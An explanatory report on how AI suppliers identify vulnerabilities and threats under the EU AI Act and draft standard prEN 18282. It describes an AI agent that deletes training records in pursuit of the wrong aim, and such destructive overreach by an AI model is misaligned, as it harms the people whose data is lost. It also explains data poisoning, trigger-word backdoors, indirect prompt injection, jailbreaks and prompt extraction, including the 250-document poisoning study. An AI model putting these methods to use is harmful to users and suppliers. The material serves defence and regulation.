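# Resilience of AI systems: how suppliers find vulnerabilities and threats, and how they detect and answer attacks

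## What suppliers have to look for, and the words they use

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a text or a decision. Most of today's systems get this ability from machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on a large collection of examples. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody writes down the rules that training produces. An AI system is resilient if it keeps working acceptably, or recovers, when somebody attacks it, its inputs are poor or something it depends on breaks.

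The supplier is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name (a "provider" in EU law). The buyer is the organisation that acquires and uses the system (a "deployer" in EU law). The supplier has to do most of the search for weaknesses because it chose the data and components and can inspect the system's inner workings.

Much of the vocabulary comes from two documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies the known attacks for the US standards institute NIST. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) is a draft standard, prEN 18282, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is meant to help suppliers meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act. The two documents differ on some terms, and neither covers everything that can go wrong.

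### One system from data to daily use

An invented supplier serves as the example here. It sells businesses an e-mail assistant that filters out spam and fraud, summarises the remaining messages, looks up information in the buyer's own documents and drafts replies.

The supplier starts by gathering data from old e-mails, users' spam reports and the web, so anyone who can publish a page or report a message has a little influence over what the model will learn. Large public datasets add another weakness, because many of them contain only links. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses for 400 million images, as Brink, van Stijn and colleagues explain in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a whitepaper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. When one of the domains expires, an attacker can buy it and put other pictures there, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on them.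 Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows when a dataset's maintainer will copy the articles can edit them just before.

Few suppliers train a large language model from scratch. The e-mail company downloads a pre-trained model and some software libraries. It then adapts the model to e-mail by training it further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The model's maker, or someone who swapped the file in transit, may have planted something in it.

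During training, the people to worry about are mostly insiders and contractors. A labeller can deliberately mislabel messages. Someone with access to the training code can attack more subtly. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the randomness in the training process to lower the model's accuracy on a few chosen categories. Honest mistakes also do damage, for instance when the test messages resemble the training messages so closely that the test fails to reveal a poor model.

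At release, the supplier decides how much access to the model to give. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If it keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders can only send it queries, but that is enough for several of the attacks below.

Once the system is in operation, strangers write much of its input, including incoming e-mails. Some users want to use the assistant for fraud. Some attachments are crooked scans, and data centres occasionally lose power. Where user reports shape the next version, operation also feeds back into training. In all the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues collected, the attackers used this feedback loop after release. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that Microsoft took down in less than a day.

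### Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk

Suppose the assistant's spam filter retrains every night on messages that users have marked as "not spam", and nobody checks who those users are. This is a vulnerability, which means a weakness in the system, its data or its components that an attack can exploit. The threat is a spammer who could open a thousand accounts and mark his own advertisements as "not spam". The threat exists as soon as such a person is plausible, even if he never acts. If he does act, that is an attack. CEN-CENELEC define an attack as an attempt, so it still counts as one if it fails.

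Whether a weakness comes with a threat depends on the circumstances. If only three trusted colleagues can mark messages, the unchecked retraining is still a weakness, but there is hardly any threat.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and CEN-CENELEC use the same definition. If a supplier estimates a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack each year and damage of €200,000, the expected loss is €10,000 a year. Such estimates are not very reliable, because attackers change their habits and there are few past cases to count. It is still useful to consider probability and severity separately, because a supplier can often reduce the damage from an attack whose probability it cannot estimate.

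Vassilev and colleagues report a similar real attack from around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would pass unnoticed. They add that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Attackers can get some control over a filter's training when it keeps learning from its users.

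### The classes of attack

Data poisoning manipulates the data a model learns from so that its behaviour changes. Sometimes the model just performs worse. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a message filter with a backdoor lets through any message that contains a certain odd phrase, but works correctly in every test without it.

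Model poisoning has the same effect, through a pre-trained model or component that the supplier builds on. The supplier's own later training does not reliably remove the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the system get it wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might change a few words until the filter passes the message, while a human reader sees nothing unusual. Many authors call this evasion. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes will work, but one who can only send queries has to experiment.

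Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on in the same stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a model to treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the sentence. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides it in a document, web page or e-mail that the model reads later. The victim is then often the user, who does not know, for example, that an invoice also contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger.

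A confidentiality attack extracts protected information: training data, model parameters, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a supplier gives a model). The attacker may only need to ask the model questions. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks under "privacy", a term that fits less well when the stolen information is a trade secret.

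Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection can overlap. The e-mail assistant looks up facts in the buyer's documents while it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could add a doctored document to that collection. CEN-CENELEC define data poisoning as manipulation of training data, then extend it to data that a system retrieves or uses in daily operation. Their definition of indirect prompt injection also covers instructions in retrieved information, so one document can fit both definitions. Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning" among the techniques of indirect prompt injection.

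The label matters because the repairs differ. Training on poisoned data changes a model's weights, and deleting the data afterwards does not undo the change. A doctored document affects an assistant only when the assistant reads it, so deleting it ends its influence on new answers. It therefore seems clearer to use "data poisoning" only for data from which a model learns. A forged document that contains a false account number but no instruction still fits neither "data poisoning" nor "prompt injection" well.

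### Misuse, noise and disruption

Misuse is the use of a working system for a harmful purpose that its supplier forbids. For example, a fraudster subscribes to the e-mail assistant and asks it for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, in the style of a well-known energy company. The assistant works as built when it writes a good reminder, and the threat is the user. A trainer who teaches staff to recognise fraud might send exactly the same request, so the supplier can't tell the purpose from the text alone. It also has to look at who is asking, how often, and what else the account is used for. Many of its remedies are aimed at users, such as identity checks, limits on use and account closures.

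If the assistant refuses, the fraudster may try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the supplier's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues count that as an attack because it tries to defeat a safeguard. Misuse that encounters no safeguard falls outside their scheme. It also fits poorly in the European draft, where CEN-CENELEC mention foreseeable misuse but aim for resilience against unauthorised third parties. A paying customer would not normally count as one.

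Noise is unintended error or variation in the input, such as a blurred scan or rain on a camera lens. It can produce the same wrong answer as an adversarial example, and the supplier often cannot tell from the error which one caused it. A test on a few thousand ordinary bad scans gives a fair estimate of how often such scans will cause errors, but it is a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker will search for a rare distortion that works and then use it every time.

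Disruption takes away or corrupts something the system runs on, such as electricity, a network connection or a memory chip. It may occur even when the model itself has no flaws. Disruption is usually unintended, but attackers can also target availability, for example with inputs that force a model to use far more computing time and energy than normal.

The security documents cover noise and disruption only briefly. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures not caused by an attacker. CEN-CENELEC define an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, which would include a power cut. But they define cybersecurity for AI systems more narrowly, as resilience against malicious third parties. A supplier that works only from a list of attacks will miss many of the ways its product can fail.

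### Why a patch is not enough

AI systems still need ordinary software security. An attacker can get the training data with a stolen password or the weights from an unprotected server, and a malicious library will run regardless of which model is used with it. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain. CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional security to other standards but assumes it still applies.

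Correcting code is not sufficient to fix an AI system, because the fault may lie in the model's weights. When a normal program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line, correct it and send out a patch. When a spam filter lets a fraudulent message through, the code may have worked correctly, and the error may lie in the combined effect of millions of weights. People can read open-source code for flaws, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that people may be unable to audit weights in the same way. The supplier therefore changes the data, retrains the model and tests it again. Retraining may change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

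In adversarial training, the supplier adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. The supplier does not know every example that attackers will use, as Brink and colleagues point out, so it has to choose a representative selection and repeat the training as new examples turn up. They also describe defences that hide the model's gradient, the information about which small changes to an input would affect the output most. These defences stopped some attacks until researchers developed others that got round them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat is called an adaptive attack. Testing a defence only against older attacks shows little about how well it would withstand an adaptive one.

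Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that as long as a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer does not eliminate those prompts. Attackers still have to find them, however, so testing before release remains useful. It can close many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers are willing to put in.

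### Five kinds of measure

Article 15(5) lists five kinds of measures, which prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The differences between them are easiest to see in the example of the spammer with a thousand accounts.

Preventing an attack means making it impossible or at least harder. The supplier counts reports only from accounts with several months of normal use. Detecting an attack means noticing that one is under way or has been tried. The supplier tests each new version on a fixed set of known spam before it goes live, and one morning the share it catches has dropped from 98 to 91 per cent. Responding means limiting the damage at once, so the supplier keeps yesterday's version in service, suspends the nightly retraining and warns its buyers. Resolving the attack means removing its cause. The supplier traces and deletes the false reports, trains the filter again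 without them and closes the route the accounts used to get in. Keeping yesterday's version in service would not have been enough, because the next retraining would have brought the problem back.

Security specialists commonly use "control" for any safeguard. CEN-CENELEC use it more narrowly, for a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of threats or attacks over time. Here, a control might be a second filter, trained on other data, that checks every message with a link to a payment page. That filter runs before, during and after an attack, so control is not the last step in a sequence.

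The attack in this example was unusually easy to detect. If the spammer had planted a backdoor, the fixed set of known spam would not have contained his trigger phrase, and the figure would have stayed at 98 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues call detecting that a model is under attack an ongoing challenge, and cite a result that recognising adversarial examples is in theory as hard as classifying them correctly. Control measures therefore have to cover attacks that nobody noticed. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume a model exposed to malicious people will sooner or later produce malicious output, and build the rest of the system accordingly. For instance, the e-mail assistant may draft a payment order, but a person has to release it.

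## Listing vulnerabilities and threats: the draft European standard prEN 18282

Suppliers of certain AI systems in the EU will soon have to show that they have protected those systems against attacks. To do that, a supplier first has to work out which attacks its system is vulnerable to. The draft standard prEN 18282 sets out a method for identifying these attacks.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, or safety components of such products. Others serve purposes that the Act lists because they can seriously affect people's lives, for instance in education, employment or law enforcement. One listed purpose is judging whether somebody is creditworthy, so the example here is an invented credit-scoring company. It sells twelve lenders a model that estimates how likely an applicant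 is to default on a loan. On the first of every month, it adds the newest applicants' records and retrains the model on the last 24 months of data.

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within it or in its environment, including in its interactions with people and other systems. Permitted solutions include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its supplier must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. The credit model has such a loop. If it rejects nearly all self-employed couriers, it will receive hardly any new records of couriers who repaid, so further training can't correct the model if it was too strict.

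Article 15(5) requires the system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The supplier must take the five kinds of measure against such attacks, from prevention to control, "where appropriate".

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) write in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the two paragraphs differ in intent. They also note that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity differently, since it includes accidental causes, yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of cybersecurity.

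The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What the standard would change, and where it stands

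An engineer can't tell from the words "appropriate" and "resilient" what to build. EU product law usually leaves such details to standards bodies. A standard becomes harmonised in the full legal sense once the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. A supplier may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to argue from the text of Article 15 alone that its measures are sufficient.

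prEN 18282 gives nobody this advantage yet. The Commission had originally asked for the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025. The draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue page, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a comment period that ended on 14 July. In September 2026 Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development.

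The January date looks plausible. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC closed its approval stage on 11 June 2026, a little over seven months later. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would complete approval in mid-December. Even so, fewer than eleven months would remain before the first duties begin, and the Commission must complete its review in that time.

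CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure, meant to save time, under which a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a mistake spotted in the summer of 2026 could remain in the first edition. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

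### Circumstances and assets

Only the introduction, the first definitions and the table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's draft are free to read. The German edition costs €149.80 or more. The table of contents shows the order of work: circumstances and assets, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and documentation. Two other documents give an idea of what a supplier might do at each step, although the clauses that are not free to read may require something different.

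Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding cybersecurity guide to Article 15. EN 304 223 is a finished standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists its 13 principles for five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The standard developed from a British code of practice and guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's cybersecurity standard, so following ETSI's does not by itself bring the legal presumption of conformity. ETSI's standard also covers only systems built on deep neural networks. The credit company's model consists of several hundred decision trees, so it falls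 outside the standard's scope, though the company can still borrow from the principles.

The draft's first step is to describe the circumstances in which the system operates. CEN-CENELEC define circumstances as short-term conditions that shape the risk in a particular situation, and the environment as the lasting conditions, such as the lenders' computer systems. Five of the credit company's twelve lenders work entirely online and never meet an applicant, which is part of the environment. A Christmas campaign for instant loans would be a circumstance. The company also notes that the smallest loan is €300 for 30 days and the largest is €10,000, that one score determines the decision on both, and that the new model goes live each month without anyone approving it.

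The next step is to make an inventory of assets, meaning everything worth protecting. AESIA also recommends an inventory of actors, the people who handle those assets, and a table that links actors to assets. In one of the guide's examples, a small company builds a system that decides on applications for public aid. The company lists its training data, model, software libraries, development tools and documentation, and records who has access to each. Ordinary office software is enough for this.

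The credit company does the same. It expected to find that its two data scientists and its system administrator can change the training data. It had overlooked the staff at all twelve lenders, who enter whether a loan was repaid, and the applicants, who each add a record by taking out a loan. Tens of thousands of strangers therefore have a small influence on this data, the company's most important asset.

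### Vulnerabilities

The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats. This order helps because a supplier can inspect its own system but has to imagine its attackers.

The draft defines two kinds of weakness that a supplier could easily confuse. A model flaw lies in the design, configuration or implementation of the model, while an operational vulnerability lies in the system's surroundings or in how people use it. The credit model has a model flaw because it treats every repaid loan as equal evidence of reliability, whether the loan was for €300 or €10,000. The automatic release on the first of the month is an operational vulnerability. The company can remove this vulnerability with a new rule, but to remove the model flaw it has to change how the model learns.

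AESIA's guide contains long tables of vulnerabilities with suggested safeguards. The vulnerabilities listed for training data include uncontrolled sources, poor management of access rights, unreliable labels and no check for poisoned samples. The tables are a useful reminder for a small supplier, but they need some sorting. "Model theft" is listed as a vulnerability although it is an attack. "Not considering the possibility of extraction attacks" describes a gap in the supplier's planning, not a weakness in the system. A supplier that copied the tables into its own file would have many entries but might still miss that a €300 loan counts as much as a €10,000 one. AESIA warns that its lists are not exhaustive and that suppliers have to extend them.

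### Threats, and the catalogues that list them

To list threats, the supplier has to consider who might exploit these weaknesses and how. It can start from catalogues that several organisations maintain. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed most of these catalogues in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, breaks attacks down into the aims an attacker pursues along the way and the techniques for reaching them, and adds case studies. This helps a supplier think through an attack from beginning to end, but ATLAS is much less useful for judging how often each attack happens. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset based on ATLAS, of which 53.6 per cent targeted the model, 35.2 per cent the data and 11.2 per cent the deployment. These proportions are a poor basis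 for dividing a security budget, because many attacks go unreported and people who poison datasets have good reason to keep it secret.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It's the best of the catalogues for checking that no whole class of attack is missing. It leaves out accidents, and it describes types of attack, so a supplier still has to work out what each type would look like in its own business.

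OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes top-ten lists of the most important risks, including one for machine learning and one for language models. AESIA recommends these lists for keeping up to date. OWASP also has a guide that pairs common attacks with safeguards. The top-ten lists give general advice, so a supplier can't use them to check whether a particular model or library has a known weakness.

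The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is meant for that kind of question. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in it, and it concentrates on development, with nothing on operation. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. It collects cases of actual harm, including accidents without an attacker, so it is also useful for Article 15(4). Most entries give the date, the system and the people harmed, but the optional fields for technical cause or attacker's intent are often empty.

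In threat intelligence, security teams continuously collect and exchange information about current attackers, including indicators of compromise, the traces that an attack leaves behind. In ordinary IT, a typical indicator is the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Fingerprints work badly for AI models, because a poisoned model gets a new one as soon as someone trains it a little further. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss ways to measure how similar a new model or dataset is to a known bad one. They also describe what a shared collection of such indicators should contain, and they find gaps and quality problems in the sources needed to build it.

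The credit company goes through the catalogues and writes down several threats. An applicant could vary his stated income until the model accepts him. A competitor could send thousands of queries and build a copy of the model. A lender's employee could mark a friend's unpaid loan as repaid. All the catalogues also mention data poisoning, but none explains how to poison a credit model, so the company calls the fraud departments of two lenders. They know an old trick in which borrowers repay small loans on time to earn a good rating, then take out large ones and disappear.

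This trick can work for a whole group against a model that learns from its applicants. Suppose a ring of 40 people work, or claim to work, as self-employed couriers in the same town. The training data contain 150 genuine couriers from there, of whom 18 (12 per cent) defaulted. The lenders refuse anyone with a predicted default rate above 5 per cent. Over ten months, each member of the ring takes out 15 loans of €300 and repays every one, which adds 600 good records. If the model simply learns the default rate of each group, its estimate for couriers falls to 18 out of 750, or 2.4 per cent, and all 40 members can now borrow €10,000.

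The attack uses only true records and involves no break-in. The 600 records make up about 0.1 per cent of the 480,000 in the training data, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Risks

Most suppliers will find more threats than they can deal with, so in the draft's next step they decide which risks matter and which they accept.

The courier fraud would clearly be profitable. If each small loan costs €20 in interest, the ring spends €12,000 to obtain €400,000. The fraud's probability is harder to estimate. The draft's definitions allow a supplier to determine it by judgement or measurement, and to express it in words or numbers. The catalogues don't provide a rate, but the lenders' own fraud records might. If two of the twelve lenders have seen the trick with small loans in the past five years, the company can hardly call it unlikely.

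The severity depends on whose losses count. The draft's general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, covers harm. Its definition of cybersecurity risk covers loss or disruption that an incident causes to an AI system, and a note mentions harm to an organisation. A company that relied on the cybersecurity definition alone would record only the lenders' €400,000 loss. Genuine couriers can also lose, because the fraud raises their group's default rate and the model may then refuse them for the next two years. AESIA puts more emphasis on harm to individuals and tells suppliers to connect each vulnerability with the risks to people's rights, health and property.

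The draft leaves overall risk management to other documents. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft numbered prEN 18228, also went to enquiry in May 2026. A supplier will need both drafts, and it would be sensible to keep one list for them.

### Measures

The longest part of the draft covers measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each of these has one clause per kind of measure, making 25 clauses in total. One more clause covers threats to generative AI, starting on page 35 and ending by page 36. Some of the other clauses will apply to language models too, but one clause on generative AI seems small given how many recent products are built on these models.

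The credit company doesn't have to put equal effort into all 25 boxes. It trains its model from scratch and uses no pre-trained components, so it can cover most of model poisoning in one sentence. If an applicant varies the income he enters until he is accepted, he is using a form of adversarial example. Keeping a history of inputs helps against this, and AESIA suggests raising an alarm when several nearly identical inputs arrive. Confidentiality deserves more attention than the company expected. In the guide's example of the aid system, the supplier had anonymised its data but still considered it a relevant risk that somebody could find out whether a particular person's record was included. It used differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that no single person's record has much effect on what the model reveals.

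Data poisoning remains the main concern, and several of the methods in AESIA's guide would miss the ring. One removes outliers, which are records with extreme values, but the record of a courier who borrows €300 and repays it has none. In another, called "reject on negative impact", the supplier trains the model with and without a batch of new data and discards the batch if it makes the model worse. Here the model gets worse for one small group, which the overall figure doesn't show.

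A third method from the guide would probably work. The supplier monitors how the data are distributed, both for single characteristics and for combinations. The ring sends in 60 records a month. If the town normally produces 500, an increase to 560 would not stand out. But the number of records combining the town and the occupation rises from about 6 a month to 66. There are thousands of combinations to check, so the company will get false alarms. AESIA advises suppliers to find out why a value is unusual before deleting it, which matters here because the new couriers may be genuine.

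To prevent the attack, the company now counts all records that share a person, bank account, device or address as one. The ring's 600 records then count as 40, and the estimate for couriers becomes 18 out of 190, or 9.5 per cent, so the lenders still refuse them. If the monitoring raises an alarm, the company responds by keeping the previous month's model in service. It resolves the problem by removing the ring's records and retraining the model.

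As a control, it runs the model from a year ago alongside the current one. An employee of the lender reviews any loan above €5,000 if the current model accepts the applicant but the old one would have refused. This limits the damage even if nobody has noticed an attack.

ETSI's standard adds the end of life, a phase that a company with monthly releases easily forgets. After two years, the credit company has 24 old models and several copies of the applicants' data on its servers. It needs last year's model for the comparison, but it should delete the models it no longer needs, because a thief could study an old model to learn about the current one.

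### Tests and the written record

The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. It then addresses combined tests and red teaming, in which testers attack the system on the supplier's behalf. Other headings concern the events in a system's life that require a test, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing.

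For the credit company, much depends on what the attacker knows. Forty people who don't know the new counting rule will fail. A ring that knows the rule, perhaps from a lender's employee, will use more people with separate accounts, devices and addresses. The company can calculate that the estimate for couriers falls below 5 per cent once more than 210 unconnected people have each added a good record, because 18 is 5 per cent of 360. It therefore tests with 200 invented people, which should leave the estimate at 5.1 per cent. A lower estimate would mean that the counting rule doesn't work as intended.

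AESIA recommends automating such tests. In its aid example, one team develops the system and another attacks it, and the attacks run again every time the developers change the model. The credit company would therefore repeat the attacks every month, before the new version goes live. Automatic tests only repeat known attacks, so the testers still have to look for new ones.

Finally, the supplier documents its work. The documentation clauses follow the order of that work, from circumstances to tests, and end with the instructions for the buyer. AESIA tells suppliers to list the system's vulnerabilities and their safeguards in the manual. That seems right for most vulnerabilities, since a lender can't guard against those it doesn't know about. But employees at twelve lenders will read this manual, so the company would be unwise to print the threshold of 210 in it. It can explain the rule to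 the buyers and keep the threshold in its internal file.

The entry for the courier fraud, one row in a table of perhaps forty, now looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Training records of the last 24 months |
| Vulnerability | Every borrower adds records, and a €300 loan counts as much as one of €10,000 |
| Threat | A fraud ring repays many small loans so that the model rates its group as safe, then defaults on large loans |
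| Measure | Count connected records as one; monitor combinations of characteristics; a person checks loans above €5,000 that last year's model would have refused |
| Test | Each month, add 200 invented good payers to the courier group in a copy of the data and retrain; pass if the predicted default rate stays above 5 per cent |
| Remaining risk | More than 210 unconnected people could still shift the estimate; a ring that prepares for over a year would also have influenced the old model; groups closer to the limit need fewer people |

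The last cell is the most useful one for whoever reviews the table next year. For instance, a group of 150 with 9 defaults starts with a default rate of 6 per cent, and 31 more good payers are enough to bring it below the limit. The counting rule would not have stopped the ring of 40 in that group, and the lenders would have depended on the employee who checks the large loans.

### How much room "where appropriate" leaves

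Critics can argue that a law requiring measures "where appropriate" requires very little. Nolte and colleagues object more generally to vague requirements in this area. For example, Article 15 requires "consistent" performance throughout the "lifecycle" without defining either term.

The draft's principles also give suppliers some discretion. Under Principle 3, a supplier may use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, but must justify them in its technical documentation. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all risks and calls for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation".

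Some of this freedom is necessary. It would be pointless to make the credit company test pre-trained components it doesn't have. And if a rule required everybody to use the same technique, that technique would probably be removing outliers, which does nothing against the courier fraud.

Under Article 43 of the Act, the supplier of a credit-scoring system assesses its own conformity, without an outside body. If it writes that monitoring combinations of characteristics was not reasonably attainable, perhaps nobody will question that justification until something goes wrong or a buyer asks. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, and a lot depends on how specific they are. A system can fail a criterion such as "the estimate stays above 5 per cent with 200 added records", but a supplier assessing its own system can always claim that it has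 "adequate resistance to poisoning".

### Insiders and the system's own conduct

The other criticism concerns the phrase "unauthorised third parties". A data scientist at the credit company who changes repayment records for a bribe is not a third party in the everyday sense, and he has permission to edit the data. AESIA's guide interprets the phrase broadly, to include people inside the organisation who act outside their proper function and legitimate users who exploit the system for illegal purposes. The draft's definition of an attack would also cover the data scientist, because it refers to unauthorised use of an asset and doesn't mention where the attacker works. However, the draft's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems again uses the phrase "malicious third parties", and the Spanish guide is not binding on courts. This ambiguity is more a legal problem than a gap in protection,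 and a supplier should include insiders in its list regardless, since they can do more damage than most outsiders.

The criticism is stronger when there is no attacker. Suppose the credit company adds an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to clean up the training data before each retraining. The agent deletes all records with missing phone numbers to make the data tidier, which removes most of the older applicants. No third party is involved, authorised or not. The draft's category of model flaws doesn't quite fit either, because it covers weaknesses that someone exploits.

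Article 15(4) can cover this case as a fault within the system, and the Commission has requested a separate standard on robustness for that paragraph. But "errors, faults or inconsistencies" suggests a malfunction, and this agent worked smoothly while pursuing the wrong aim. A supplier that takes its list of threats only from prEN 18282 could easily leave this case out. The credit company can list the agent's permission to delete records as a vulnerability in the same table, and limit that permission before the next retraining.

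## Manipulated training data: the experiment with 250 documents

The courier ring in the credit example needed 600 records in a training set of 480,000. Language models learn from far larger datasets. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning large models a lot of work. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published an experiment that contradicts this assumption. They planted the same backdoor in models of very different sizes, and 250 documents were enough for each model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

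### How the experiment worked

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power.

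The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, continued with a trigger word and ended in random gibberish. This was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test whether the amount of clean text mattered, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting conditions, which produced 72 models.

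The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable, as they are in gibberish. Each model continued 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the trigger at the end and once without it. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the generated text was noticeably worse.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at all of them with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

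| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had by far the highest share of poisoned data but showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents this difference disappeared, and all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text also had little effect.

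### Why a constant number matters

The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training set. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the data. For the largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

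Training on more data would make a supplier safer if an attack's success depended on the percentage of manipulated documents, but not if it depends on their number. In that case, more data may even increase the risk, because a larger collection draws on more websites where somebody could plant such documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples and that a model seems to need a certain number of training steps that include poison. Another likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contradict the poisoned text. In the credit example, the records of 150 genuine couriers shifted the estimate in the opposite direction, so the ring had to outnumber them. But hardly any normal document contains a rare trigger word, so adding another billion documents would hardly affect what the model learns about what should follow it.

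The pattern also held for a second behaviour, in which the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. It held again when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch. There, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the full dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Can 250 documents permanently corrupt any model?

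The study doesn't support the claim, made in some press reports, that a few hundred documents can permanently corrupt any AI model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading models, and Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the trend continues beyond that. "Corrupt" is also misleading, since the models worked normally without the trigger.

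The behaviour, producing gibberish on command, was simple and fairly harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that this result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

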